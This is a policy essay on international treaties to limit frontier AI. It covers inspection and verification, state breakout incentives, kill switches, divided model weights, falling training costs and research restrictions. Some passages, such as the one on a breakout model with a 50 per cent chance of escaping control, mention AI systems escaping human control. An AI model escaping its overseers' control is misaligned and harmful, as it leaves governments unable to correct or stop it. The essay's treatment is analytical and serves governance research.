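More inspectors with wider access would catch more cheating. States often refuse such access, however, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. In each period, a secret effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. The cheat loses the rewards of the agreement, worth *S*, if it is caught or if it succeeds and reveals its new weapons. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay if

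[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

where *G* is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished. Suppose *G* is 50, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors must be able to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, they must detect 87.5 per cent. Three independent checks that each caught half of all attempts would just be enough. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that plans to cheat will prepare for all of them.

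The agreement must also be safe for the state being inspected. If inspectors learn enough to make an attack or an arms race attractive to their own government, that government may break the agreement. Suppose that catching 87.5 per cent of attempts to cheat requires visits to every military base, and that visits to half the bases would reveal enough for a successful attack. Then no level of inspection could catch that share of attempts without exposing the inspected state to attack.

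Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam. The inspectors could not prove that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships, which spies could count, but not their armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

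In the model, monitors never accuse an innocent state. In practice some evidence will be ambiguous, so Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand that work on a cluster stop.

For AI, the conflict between inspection and secrecy seems fairly mild when inspectors only count chips. Many large data centres are civilian, and even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The conflict is much more severe when inspectors want to know what the chips did, because the evidence includes model weights, code and data that a rival would want to steal. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a further difficulty with technology that has both civilian and military uses: states want to restrain military competition without giving up the civilian benefits.

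Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest to check. The draft would give them fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated checks. This may be the only way to get generals to agree, but a rival would expect cheating at exactly these sites.

Politics can also change what states will accept. Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a New Books Network summary.

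### Checks that reveal less

The most ambitious way to ease the conflict is to let inspectors test a model without seeing it. Using Confidential Computing, the owner supplies an encrypted model and the inspectors supply an encrypted test. The hardware runs only a program that both sides have examined, and it releases only the result, perhaps just a pass or a fail. The AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging, but success with a willing company doesn't show that the method would work against a state trying to defeat it.

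Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler method, which limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training a model across many chips takes far more communication between them than answering questions in text. With slow enough connections, a data centre could keep serving customers but not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see the code. The method would need only minor changes to existing equipment, though new training techniques that use less communication would weaken it.

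If none of this satisfies the other members, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm they stay off. Inspectors would learn almost nothing except where the chips are, and governments could do this now. But the owner can't use hardware that may have cost billions, and an army that relied on it would probably refuse. Until the better methods are ready, a government that wanted to keep its secrets might have to shut down many chips the treaty would otherwise let it use.

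## Would the temptation to break away grow as the project nears success?

The reward for breaking away grows as the project advances, and a state that succeeds has less to fear from the others. Inspectors can report a breakout, but the other members still have to stop it. Early in the project they probably could, because a member that left with a mediocre model would gain little and the others could cut off its chips and trade. Near the end, a member that left might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and then it would not need to worry about sanctions.

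MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, worries that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Other countries with chips might then abandon the agreement and race too. MIRI's concern is mainly about countries outside its proposed treaty, but members are at least as likely to have the chips and experts needed for such a dash.

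### Three forms of breakout

A member can stay in the agreement and collect its benefits while running a secret national project that trains a forbidden model out of inspectors' sight. The Soviet Union did something similar with biological weapons. It signed the convention banning them in 1972, then built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true scale only from defectors. A secret AI project would probably be slow because it could use only the chips it could hide.

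A state that withdraws openly can use all its own chips, but it also warns other states, though the warning may be short. In 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day to go. In January 2003, it said it had only that one day left to wait. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Finally, a host state can seize the joint project's data centres on its own soil. It would get working chips and perhaps a nearly finished model. In July 1956 Egypt took over the Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mostly British and French, in a single night. Britain and France took more than three months to land troops and soon withdrew under American pressure, leaving Egypt in control of the canal. A host can also exclude its partners by law, as the United States did when it shut Britain out of atomic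 work.

### The condition for staying

A member does at least as well by staying if

*s* ≥ π*W* + (1 − π)*f*

where *s* is its share of the joint project, π is the chance that a breakout succeeds, *W* is what success is worth and *f* is what the member has left after failing. As in the joining condition, 1 is the value of the whole prize. If success is worth more than the member's share, it should stay as long as π is no higher than (*s* − *f*)/(*W* − *f*).

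Suppose a member owns a quarter of the project (*s* = 0.25) and would keep a tenth of the prize after a failed breakout (*f* = 0.1), because some countries would still trade with it. These numbers are only illustrative.

| What a successful breakout is worth (*W*) | The member stays unless its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 0.75 | 23% |
| 1 | 17% |

The top row describes a project far from finished. A member that succeeds in breaking away gets a useful model but then faces sanctions, so success is worth only slightly more than staying. In the bottom row, success means being the only one with superintelligence. The member's share and its punishment for failure are the same in both rows, but a gamble that looked foolish in the top row is attractive in the bottom one.

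Harsher punishment helps less than one might expect. If a failed breakout left the member with nothing, the figure in the bottom row would rise only from 17 to 25 per cent. To keep the member loyal when it had an even chance of success, failure would have to bring a loss equal to half the value of the whole prize, which probably means war rather than sanctions.

If a member that breaks away would either win everything or end up with nothing, it stays as long as its chance of success is no bigger than its share. In MacAskill's coalition, the United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founders about 2 per cent each on average. Canada or the Netherlands would have little to lose by breaking away, but also little chance of succeeding. The United States would have the most to lose, but also by far the best chance, with half the data centres on its territory.

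A member's share is also worth less if it expects another member to break away first. If the member with a quarter share thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a partner will seize everything, staying is worth only 0.15 to it. If *f* stays the same, the figure in the bottom row falls from 17 to about 6 per cent. The commitment problem that can prevent an agreement can therefore also break one up, since a member that would have stayed if it trusted its partners may leave if it doesn't.

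### Breakout time and response time

A breakout's chance of success depends mostly on whether breakout time is shorter than response time, the time the others need to detect and stop it. The idea comes from nuclear policy, where breakout time usually means the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile to keep its breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in early 2023 a Pentagon official estimated Iran's breakout time at about twelve days.

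*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, applies the idea to AI and points out that AI models help researchers build their successors, whereas a stock of uranium doesn't run the centrifuges any faster. Going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability should therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80. (The contrast with uranium is a little overdrawn. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent already takes about nine tenths of the work needed for a bomb, so the last stretch is short there too.)

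Suppose the project takes eight months to go from 60 to 80 per cent complete, and four more to finish. A member that breaks away at 60 per cent then needs a year to finish alone, while one that leaves at 80 per cent needs four months. Suppose also that the other members take between two and twelve months to notice, agree on a response and carry it out, with every length equally likely. The early breakout always fails, and the later one succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If staying gives a member a quarter of the benefits, a successful breakout gives it all of them and a failed one gives it nothing, the member would stay only if a breakout took more than about ten months.

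Nobody knows how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability, and Barnett and Scher list this as an open research question. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and twelve for the fastest planned one that would draw a gigawatt. Those figures matter for a country that has chips but nowhere to put them, but a host state that seizes a working data centre can skip construction.

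Scher and colleagues concede that their draft may leave breakout time too short, because it lets countries keep their AI chips. If the world dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Their draft allows the chips because governments are more likely to accept such a treaty and people can go on using existing AI. They hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will make up for the shorter warning.

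Their draft also requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and surrender its chipmaking equipment as well as its large clusters. The state can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. Finke recommends only four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. He is worried instead that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to catch up, and that members would need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead of it.

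Four months is very little warning if the departing member is the danger. Twelve months is better, but a government that is leaving to build superintelligence won't surrender the chips it needs. The other members would at least learn its intentions from the refusal. They would then have to decide whether to attack its data centres, and if the state had nuclear weapons, they might well hesitate until the breakout was complete. Strict exit rules can also backfire. Finke warns that a government is more likely to violate an agreement if it changes its mind about the risks and sees no acceptable way out.

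### The last-round problem

States often keep agreements that nobody can enforce because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year to each member, while cheating brings 3 at once and ends the agreement. A member does better by keeping the agreement when ten years remain, but by cheating when only two remain. If each member expects the others to cheat with two years left, the third-last year is effectively the last one, so each does better by cheating then. The same reasoning applies to the year before, and so on back to the beginning.

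This rarely happens so neatly, because members usually don't know when their dealings will end. If each year has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, a member can expect nine more years after the current one, so it has good reason to cooperate. In this example, cheating becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds one in three. Members could therefore cooperate for years while superintelligence seemed distant, then stop trusting each other when forecasters began to agree that it was close.

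Superintelligence might be the last round of a repeated game, because its owner would no longer need anyone's goodwill. Finke assumes that great powers will be unable to shut down each other's AI, so they will comply mainly to protect their reputations. He notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, and nobody knows whether they will.

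A fixed expiry date would make the problem worse. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. By the time the limits expired, Japanese designers had done much of the work on the *Yamato*, a ship almost twice that size. Finke expects AI developers to prepare in the same way during the last months of an agreement if they are confident that governments won't renew it. He still recommends a fixed period. At the end of it, a new organisation would set conditions for safe development, and members would then raise the compute limit gradually. Many small increases are safer than one big one, provided that no single increase is enough to give anyone a decisive advantage.

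MacAskill's plan has a more obvious last round. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's note, an expert committee would, if necessary, rule on when the project had achieved AGI, which would start the five-year limit for agreeing on permanent terms. Every government would know from the ruling that time was running out. Keeping the milestone vague might help a little, but members need to share test results for safety, and they would learn much the same thing from those results.

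In experiments, people who play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times often cooperate until shortly before the end, even though game theory predicts that they will cheat from the start. This gives some reason to hope that an AI project could hold together for most of its life, but a breakout would do the most damage near the end.

### Would a breakaway start too far behind?

A joint project with most of the world's best chips and researchers should be well ahead of anything one member could build in secret. The joint project might finish first and then be strong enough to stop the breakaway. This argument works well for a secret national project, and fairly well for open withdrawal if the departing state has to start again from older models.

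It assumes the breakaway can't take the project's work with it. Dividing the model's weights might prevent a member from copying it, but that member's citizens would probably have worked in the laboratory, and they would go home knowing which methods had succeeded. The project must also keep moving to stay ahead. MacAskill wants it to have a large lead so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, but a secret rival could use each month of delay to catch up. Finke puts the current American lead over China at around seven months. If a joint project had a similar lead over a secret rival, an eight-month pause would use it up.

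Under a ban like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, no project would be ahead. The strongest permitted models would be available to everyone, and the first country to cheat would take the lead.

The data centres become more valuable as the project's lead grows, so the lead does nothing to discourage a host state from seizing them.

### Would a breakaway be too dangerous for its owner?

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating, because anyone who believes it could overpower a great power's armed forces should accept that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. They add that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when it would be hardest to control. They don't say how likely a loss of control is.

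The same argument applies to breakouts. If a model built in a hurry has a 50 per cent chance of escaping control, building it first is worth half as much to the member. In the example with a quarter share, the member would then break away only if its chance of building the model first exceeded 37.5 per cent, rather than 17 per cent. If the chance of keeping control were below 25 per cent, breaking away would be a mistake even if nobody tried to stop it.

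This kind of fear should discourage a secret project most, because it would be working fast with few experts and little outside advice. The argument also depends on leaders understanding the danger and caring more about their country's survival than about dominance, which Katzke and Futerman assume but don't try to prove.

A host state has less to fear, because it would be seizing a model that others had developed carefully. If the project's researchers learned how to control superintelligence, they would also remove a major reason for members not to seize it. This deterrent would be weakest when the project was closest to success. Some members might even leave out of fear. A government that thought the joint project was reckless could persuade itself that the world would be safer if it finished the work alone, an attitude Tan calls the "saviour premium".

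### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill proposes kill switches and divided model weights mainly to stop a host state from using anything it seizes. At least six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock the weights.

Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing for the weights. This method divides a secret number, such as an encryption key, among several people. If any two of them should be able to recover the number, each gets a different point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number. Two points determine the line and so reveal the number. One point gives no information about the number, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. To require six people, the line is replaced with a curve that takes six points to determine. Under MacAskill's rule, the United States and its four Five Eyes partners would still be one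 short of the required six.

Splitting the key among several parties protects stored copies of the model very well, but not a model in use. A host that seized a data centre in the middle of a job might get a working model without the others' parts of the key, unless secure hardware kept the weights locked inside the chips.

The kill switch is supposed to cover that gap, but the host controls the building. If the switch works by sending a shutdown signal, the host's soldiers could cut the cable before the signal arrived. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run would be safer, because cutting the cable would shut them down. Scher and colleagues suggest a version in which new chips contain hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries. The locks would have to withstand engineers with physical access to the chips and the resources of a state.

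Such a system would also make it easy to stop the project by mistake or to blackmail it. If any one of nine countries could stop it, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of doing so wrongly, the project would be wrongly shut down about once every twelve years. Requiring three countries to act together would make accidents very rare. A host planning a seizure would then have to win over six of the other eight, or keep them undecided until it was too late.

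MacAskill suspects the United States would refuse to let other countries switch off data centres on its soil. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns part of the project's chips and can destroy only its own. Under this arrangement, a host that seized the project would lose its partners' chips but keep its own.

Kill switches could also discourage open withdrawal. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install them in each other's declared clusters, though they leave this out of their treaty text. Each country could then permanently disable the other's chips if the other left. But a government could also disable its rival's chips just as it broke away itself. Neither side would feel safe unless it was sure it could respond in time. Switches also would not work against a secret project, whose chips inspectors have never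 seen.

### Dispersed data centres

Spreading the data centres across several countries limits what any one host can seize. The other members would still have computing power, and they would have the same model if they can unlock the weights without the host. The 1946 atomic plan would have spread its plants across countries for this reason.

Under MacAskill's plan, half of the project's compute would still be in the United States, partly because electricity is cheaper there and partly to make the offer attractive. Suppose the project is four months from success and would take twice as long with half the chips, so that an American breakout would need eight months. If the other members' response time is again anywhere between two and twelve months, the breakout would have a 40 per cent chance of success. With a 52 per cent share and *f* at 0.1, the United States should stay as long as that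 chance is below 47 per cent, so it would stay, but by a narrow margin. Losing half the chips might well slow the work by less than half, because progress also depends on ideas. If the breakout needed only seven months, its chance of success would rise to 50 per cent and the United States would do better to leave.

Dispersal relies on the remaining members working together after a seizure. They might instead race the host and each other, using the data centres they still had. Even before a seizure, each extra site gives spies another place to steal the weights. Scher and colleagues suggest putting important facilities in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if a member withdrew. The third country would then be the host, with the same temptation. Choosing a country too weak to exploit the technology would reduce that risk, but it might not be able to keep a stronger member's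 army out.

Outside rivals might also deter a breakout by threatening sabotage, although Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on such threats.

### Can the world stay a safe distance away?

*AI breakout time* proposes limiting AI models so that others would have time to respond before a breakout succeeded. Governments would aim to set the limit so that a well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones, which the post defines as models that can improve themselves without human help or enable biological attacks. This target is deliberately cautious, so that even if the estimate were three times too long, there should still be about a year to react.

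Governments could increase breakout time by permitting only weaker models or allowing each developer fewer chips. If a better training method leaked, they would tighten one of these limits. The post estimates that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at current rates, so a pause would have to undo some progress as well as stop it. It suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. But it says openly available models are only six to eight months behind the leaders, and nobody can recall them, so most of the extra time would have to come from taking away chips.

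A permanent or very long halt could, in principle, keep countries far from the stage at which a breakout would take only months, but a joint project that intends to build superintelligence must eventually pass through it. Its members would need to install the switches, divide the keys and disperse the data centres well before then. A government that expects to be able to seize the project soon has a strong reason to delay these safeguards.

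## How long could the monopoly last as training gets cheaper?

An agreed monopoly can also end without anyone breaking the rules. Most of the proposed agreements limit training compute, because inspectors can count it. But governments want to limit what AI can do, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Developers find better methods and better data, chips improve, and knowledge of what works spreads. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a compute limit even if the limit were lower than what developers commonly use. Eventually a company that had always obeyed the limit could train a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

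### How fast is training getting cheaper?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. The data leave out post-training, which includes teaching a model to reason through a problem before it answers.

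Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of ability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

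The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models. The second Llama family alone would give a fourfold fall each year, and the newest a twentyfold fall. Allowing for statistical error, *k* could be anywhere from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out models trained on the output of stronger models, a shortcut called distillation.

An authority would worry most about how quickly followers can match an existing ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate, counting distilled models. Its author, Aaron Scher, also helped draft the institute's treaty. Using models released between March 2023 and September 2025, he tracked the least compute that any model had needed so far to reach each of several ability levels. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about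 60-fold. Followers move faster partly because they know the goal is achievable and can use distillation. One early distilled model kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities using about 3 per cent of the training compute.

A critic commenting on the full post objected that the method could hardly be reliable, because the rates for individual levels ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000 depending on which data Scher used. The critic added that newer models may be better at the tests than at real work. Scher doesn't rely on the method alone either, and expects about a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

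The two disagreed less about what would happen next. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, above the limit in Scher's treaty. Scher forecast that a year later a developer could match it with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the critic forecast 3 × 10²³, both well below the limit.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year once post-training is included. The 80 per cent interval is twofold to fiftyfold, and the author says the guess might be different on another day.

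### When would a banned ability become legal?

If an ability needs *G* times the permitted compute today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will reach the limit after ln *G* / ln *g* years. The table applies this formula to the main estimates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needs 10 times the limit today | Needs 100 times | Needs 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (pre-training only) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
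| 6-fold (leading models) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold (catch-up, median) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold (catch-up, weighted average) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Even a much stricter limit adds little time. MAGIC's limit is a thousand times lower than MacAskill's, which would delay a given ability by 6.3 years at the slowest rate and by 1.7 years at the fastest. That might be enough for the short slowdowns that Forethought wants, but it is far too short for the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind. To keep an ability out of reach for twenty years at the threefold rate, the limit would have to start about 3.5 billion times below what the ability needs today.

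Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump of that size would shorten the 4.2 years in the table to 2.4. Governments might also get almost no warning of a jump, instead of the years of warning they would get from steady progress.

Better chips make a banned ability cheaper to reach, both for companies inside the rules and for anyone prepared to break them. Unlike better methods, they don't bring the ability below a limit in FLOP, which counts arithmetic operations. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would make an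 ability a hundred times cheaper in 3.2 years. At the 60-fold rate, it would take almost exactly one year. The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy has already fallen at close to the slower of these rates, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

### Would a monopoly slow this down?

All these rates come from a period of open competition, when many companies ran large experiments and learned from each other's models. An agreed monopoly would change both conditions.

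Outsiders would be unable to run large experiments, so they would miss some algorithmic improvements and struggle to tell which of their ideas were worth pursuing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team, which found that the biggest past advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that trend continued up to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less compute.

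But the figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation from small experiments across at least five orders of magnitude, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP still allows substantial tests. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, with about a third of that. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better training data, and notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A company can improve its data by filtering text or paying experts to write examples, without approaching the limit.

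An authority could also keep its best models to itself, so that outsiders could distil only older ones. The catch-up rates of 16 and 60 reflect conditions in which followers can often learn from leaders, either through published weights or by collecting answers from a model that anyone can pay to use. For an ability that only the authority had reached, the threefold and sixfold estimates are probably more accurate.

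Most plans for a joint project promise other countries access to its AI. MacAskill's coalition, for example, would sell some of its models to countries in good standing, and every customer could save the answers as training data. The authority could limit how much each customer asks, or keep its most dangerous abilities out of the versions it sells, but either step makes the offer less attractive to the countries it is supposed to win over.

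However, if outsiders can use permitted AI models to look for better training methods, they could progress faster than the historical rates, even with fewer people and smaller experiments.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

Cheaper training lets more people build AI of a given ability, and it lets the leaders build more capable AI with the same budget. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) called these the access effect and the performance effect in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, which is about AI that needs less data. Pilz and colleagues extended the idea to AI that needs less spending on compute.

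Suppose the authority has a hundred times as much compute as its largest rival, and both use methods that improve sixfold a year. The rival reaches the authority's present level after 2.6 years, but by then the authority has made another 2.6 years of progress. On the scale Ho and colleagues use, a hundredfold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.77 points, slightly less than the 0.88 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5. As long as neither side's budget changes and both know the same methods, this gap lasts indefinitely. It widens if the authority buys more chips or keeps its discoveries secret, and narrows if the authority pauses.

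Under a ban with no joint project, everyone can train models up to the limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held constant, better methods would still raise scores by about 0.3 points a year, compared with 0.55 for leading models in recent years. At that pace, a ban on large training runs would roughly halve the rate of progress, and models trained at the limit would take about three years to improve as much as GPT-5 did over GPT-4o.

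How much a lasting lead helps depends on the danger. It helps in direct competition, where success depends on being better than the opponent. An authority with stronger AI could find and repair software weaknesses before an attacker with a weaker model found them, and its members might stay militarily superior however much everyone else improved. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small advantage can bring large rewards in contests of this kind, such as financial trading.

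Other dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen stays dangerous even when someone else has a better one, because the stronger model may not find a cure in time. The same is true of AI that escapes human control. A cautious authority might recognise such a model and refuse to build it, but cheaper training would eventually give less careful people the same choice.

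Some dangerous models may never have needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues mention that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the MIRI treaty starts to require approval. Similar tools could help design biological weapons, and a limit aimed at general-purpose models would not cover them.

A lead can also lose its value when an ability reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a noticeably better program, and others have caught up. If some military use of AI had a similar ceiling, the authority's models would lose their advantage in that field even if it continued its research. It might still have more chips, which would let it run more copies of the same model.

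An agreed monopoly meant to keep one country from dominating the rest could therefore work for as long as the project stayed ahead. If it is instead meant to keep everyone else from gaining a particular ability, the years in the table are a better guide to how long it would last.

### How methods and models spread

Publication used to be the main way that methods spread. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. With companies publishing less, Pilz and colleagues think improvements now spread mainly when employees change jobs. Others leak, or a second team discovers them independently.

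An authority could close some of these channels. Its staff would have fewer rival laboratories to move to, and it could decide what they published. But researchers from many countries would eventually go home, and secrecy would make it harder for member states to know what the project was doing.

Open models spread abilities faster than any of this, because anyone who downloads the weights can skip the training. They are six to eight months behind the leaders, according to *AI breakout time*. If the compute needed to catch up falls 16- to 60-fold a year, a developer seven months behind needs a fifth to an eleventh of the compute the leader used, which helps explain how companies with far smaller budgets keep up.

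The starting date of an agreement matters a great deal because outsiders can keep fine-tuning any model that is open on that day, or use it to train smaller models. If the authority then publishes nothing and outsiders obey the limit, open models should fall further behind. But if governments delay the agreement by a year, another year's worth of open models will become permanently available. Theft could have the same effect as publication at any time. A government that stole the project's weights could use them secretly, and a criminal group might sell them to anyone.

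### Lowering the threshold

Governments could keep pace by lowering the compute limit as methods improve. If the limit in the MIRI treaty is right today and the compute needed falls threefold a year, the limit would have to drop to 3 × 10²² FLOP after about 3.2 years. A single H100 running at half its peak speed could do that much computation in a year. At the 16-fold rate, the limit would have to drop to the same level in 15 months.

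Inspectors who began by watching data centres would then have to watch individual chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous if the trend continued. They aren't sure anyone could monitor such machines, and they think it would be wrong to try.

A falling limit also covers more harmless work each year. Hospitals, universities and small companies that had nothing to do with frontier AI would need permission for projects that used to be legal, and would press their governments to resist the next reduction. Officials couldn't be sure how far to lower the limit, because estimates of progress vary widely. If they cut it to a third each year when it needed to fall to a tenth, it would be more than 11 times too high after two years.

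Lowering the limit makes most sense as a way to gain a few years, and it works better if something else slows the improvement in methods.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues want to slow that improvement directly by banning research that would make AI more capable in general. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry that someone might otherwise find a new way of building AI that needs far less compute, which would make the chip controls almost irrelevant.

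Their argument used the threefold estimate. About a month later, Scher's own expectation had risen to 20-fold, at least for catching up. The higher figure strengthens the case for restrictions but also means that restricting would be harder.

Even imperfect restrictions would help. If they halved the pace of improvement, a threefold yearly fall in training requirements would become about 1.7-fold, and an ability that needs 100 times the limit would stay above it for 8.4 years instead of 4.2. At the 16-fold rate, that time would rise from 1.7 years to 3.3. A partial ban therefore adds much more time when progress is already slow.

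Scher and colleagues think restrictions on AI research can be enforced because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments already restrict some nuclear and chemical research. But nuclear weapons research needs rare materials and special facilities, while an AI researcher can test a small idea on a rented server. The number of people with the right skills could also grow quickly, especially if AI can supply some of them.

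The line between banned and permitted work would be hard to draw. Better training data may account for much of the progress, but a company preparing data for a medical model does much the same work as one trying to build a more capable general model. Researchers who study how models reason to make them safer may also learn how to make them reason better. A ban would therefore either block some of this medical and safety work or allow some dangerous progress. Scher and colleagues want narrow rules but accept that the rules might have to cover a fairly broad range of AI work.

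### Controlling chips and hiring researchers

Chip controls are easier to enforce than a research ban. If members bought all the best new chips, outsiders would be left with old ones and lose the gains from better hardware. If better methods made training three times cheaper each year, this loss would add about a year to the time it takes for an ability to become a hundred times cheaper for outsiders. At the 60-fold rate, it would add only about a month. Limiting how many chips outsiders have does more, because it can stop them from doing a large training run at any price, but the chips they already own become more useful every time methods improve.

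Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run existing models but can't train new ones. If engineers managed this, countries could have plenty of computing power for everyday use without being able to train rival models. Developing the chips would take years, and it wouldn't affect the ordinary chips already sold.

A country outside the agreement could still catch up, and members might then want to leave. International law lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely example of such a change. This argument would be weak in court, since everyone can foresee that training will get cheaper, but a worried government probably wouldn't wait for a ruling before leaving.

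The authority could also try to employ the people who might otherwise help its competitors. If 10,000 researchers were worth hiring at $1 million a year each, they would cost $10 billion a year, which is 1% of the cost of the $1 trillion training run that MacAskill expects. A loose precedent is the centre in Moscow that Western governments, Japan and Russia set up after the Soviet Union collapsed, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

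Hiring all the experts would get more expensive over time, though, because universities would keep training new ones. And if nearly all of them worked for the authority, few people outside it would be able to check its claims about safety. Under a ban with no project, governments could pay researchers to work on safety instead, but some would find that less interesting than building the most powerful systems in the world.

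### Using the time to build defences

If a dangerous ability will spread anyway, delaying it is useful mainly because it gives governments time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues recommend that leading developers test their models for dangerous abilities and tell governments early what they find. Governments could then protect the systems most at risk, or control something else that an attacker needs. For biological weapons, they could require companies that make DNA to order to screen each request, and restrict the sale of some laboratory equipment. Those controls would still work after the AI became cheap.

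An authority that builds AI has an advantage here over one that only forbids it, because its models would be stronger than those an attacker could get. It could use them to search for security flaws in hospitals, banks and power grids before attackers found them with weaker models. This works only if the authority can control its own models. Defenders would also need legal permission to enter private networks, and protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean reading their messages.

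Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. Some weapons may cost far less to use than to stop, and even where defenders should eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. For example, it may eventually be possible to secure every important computer system, but AI that can break into them will probably arrive before that work is finished. A hospital that replaces its software once a decade may not be ready within four years, the longest estimate, let alone within one year, the shortest.

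## Who would control the authority, and how would its monopoly end?

If the authority kept its monopoly even as training AI became cheaper, its members might be unable to control it or close it down.

### Could the project become a world government?

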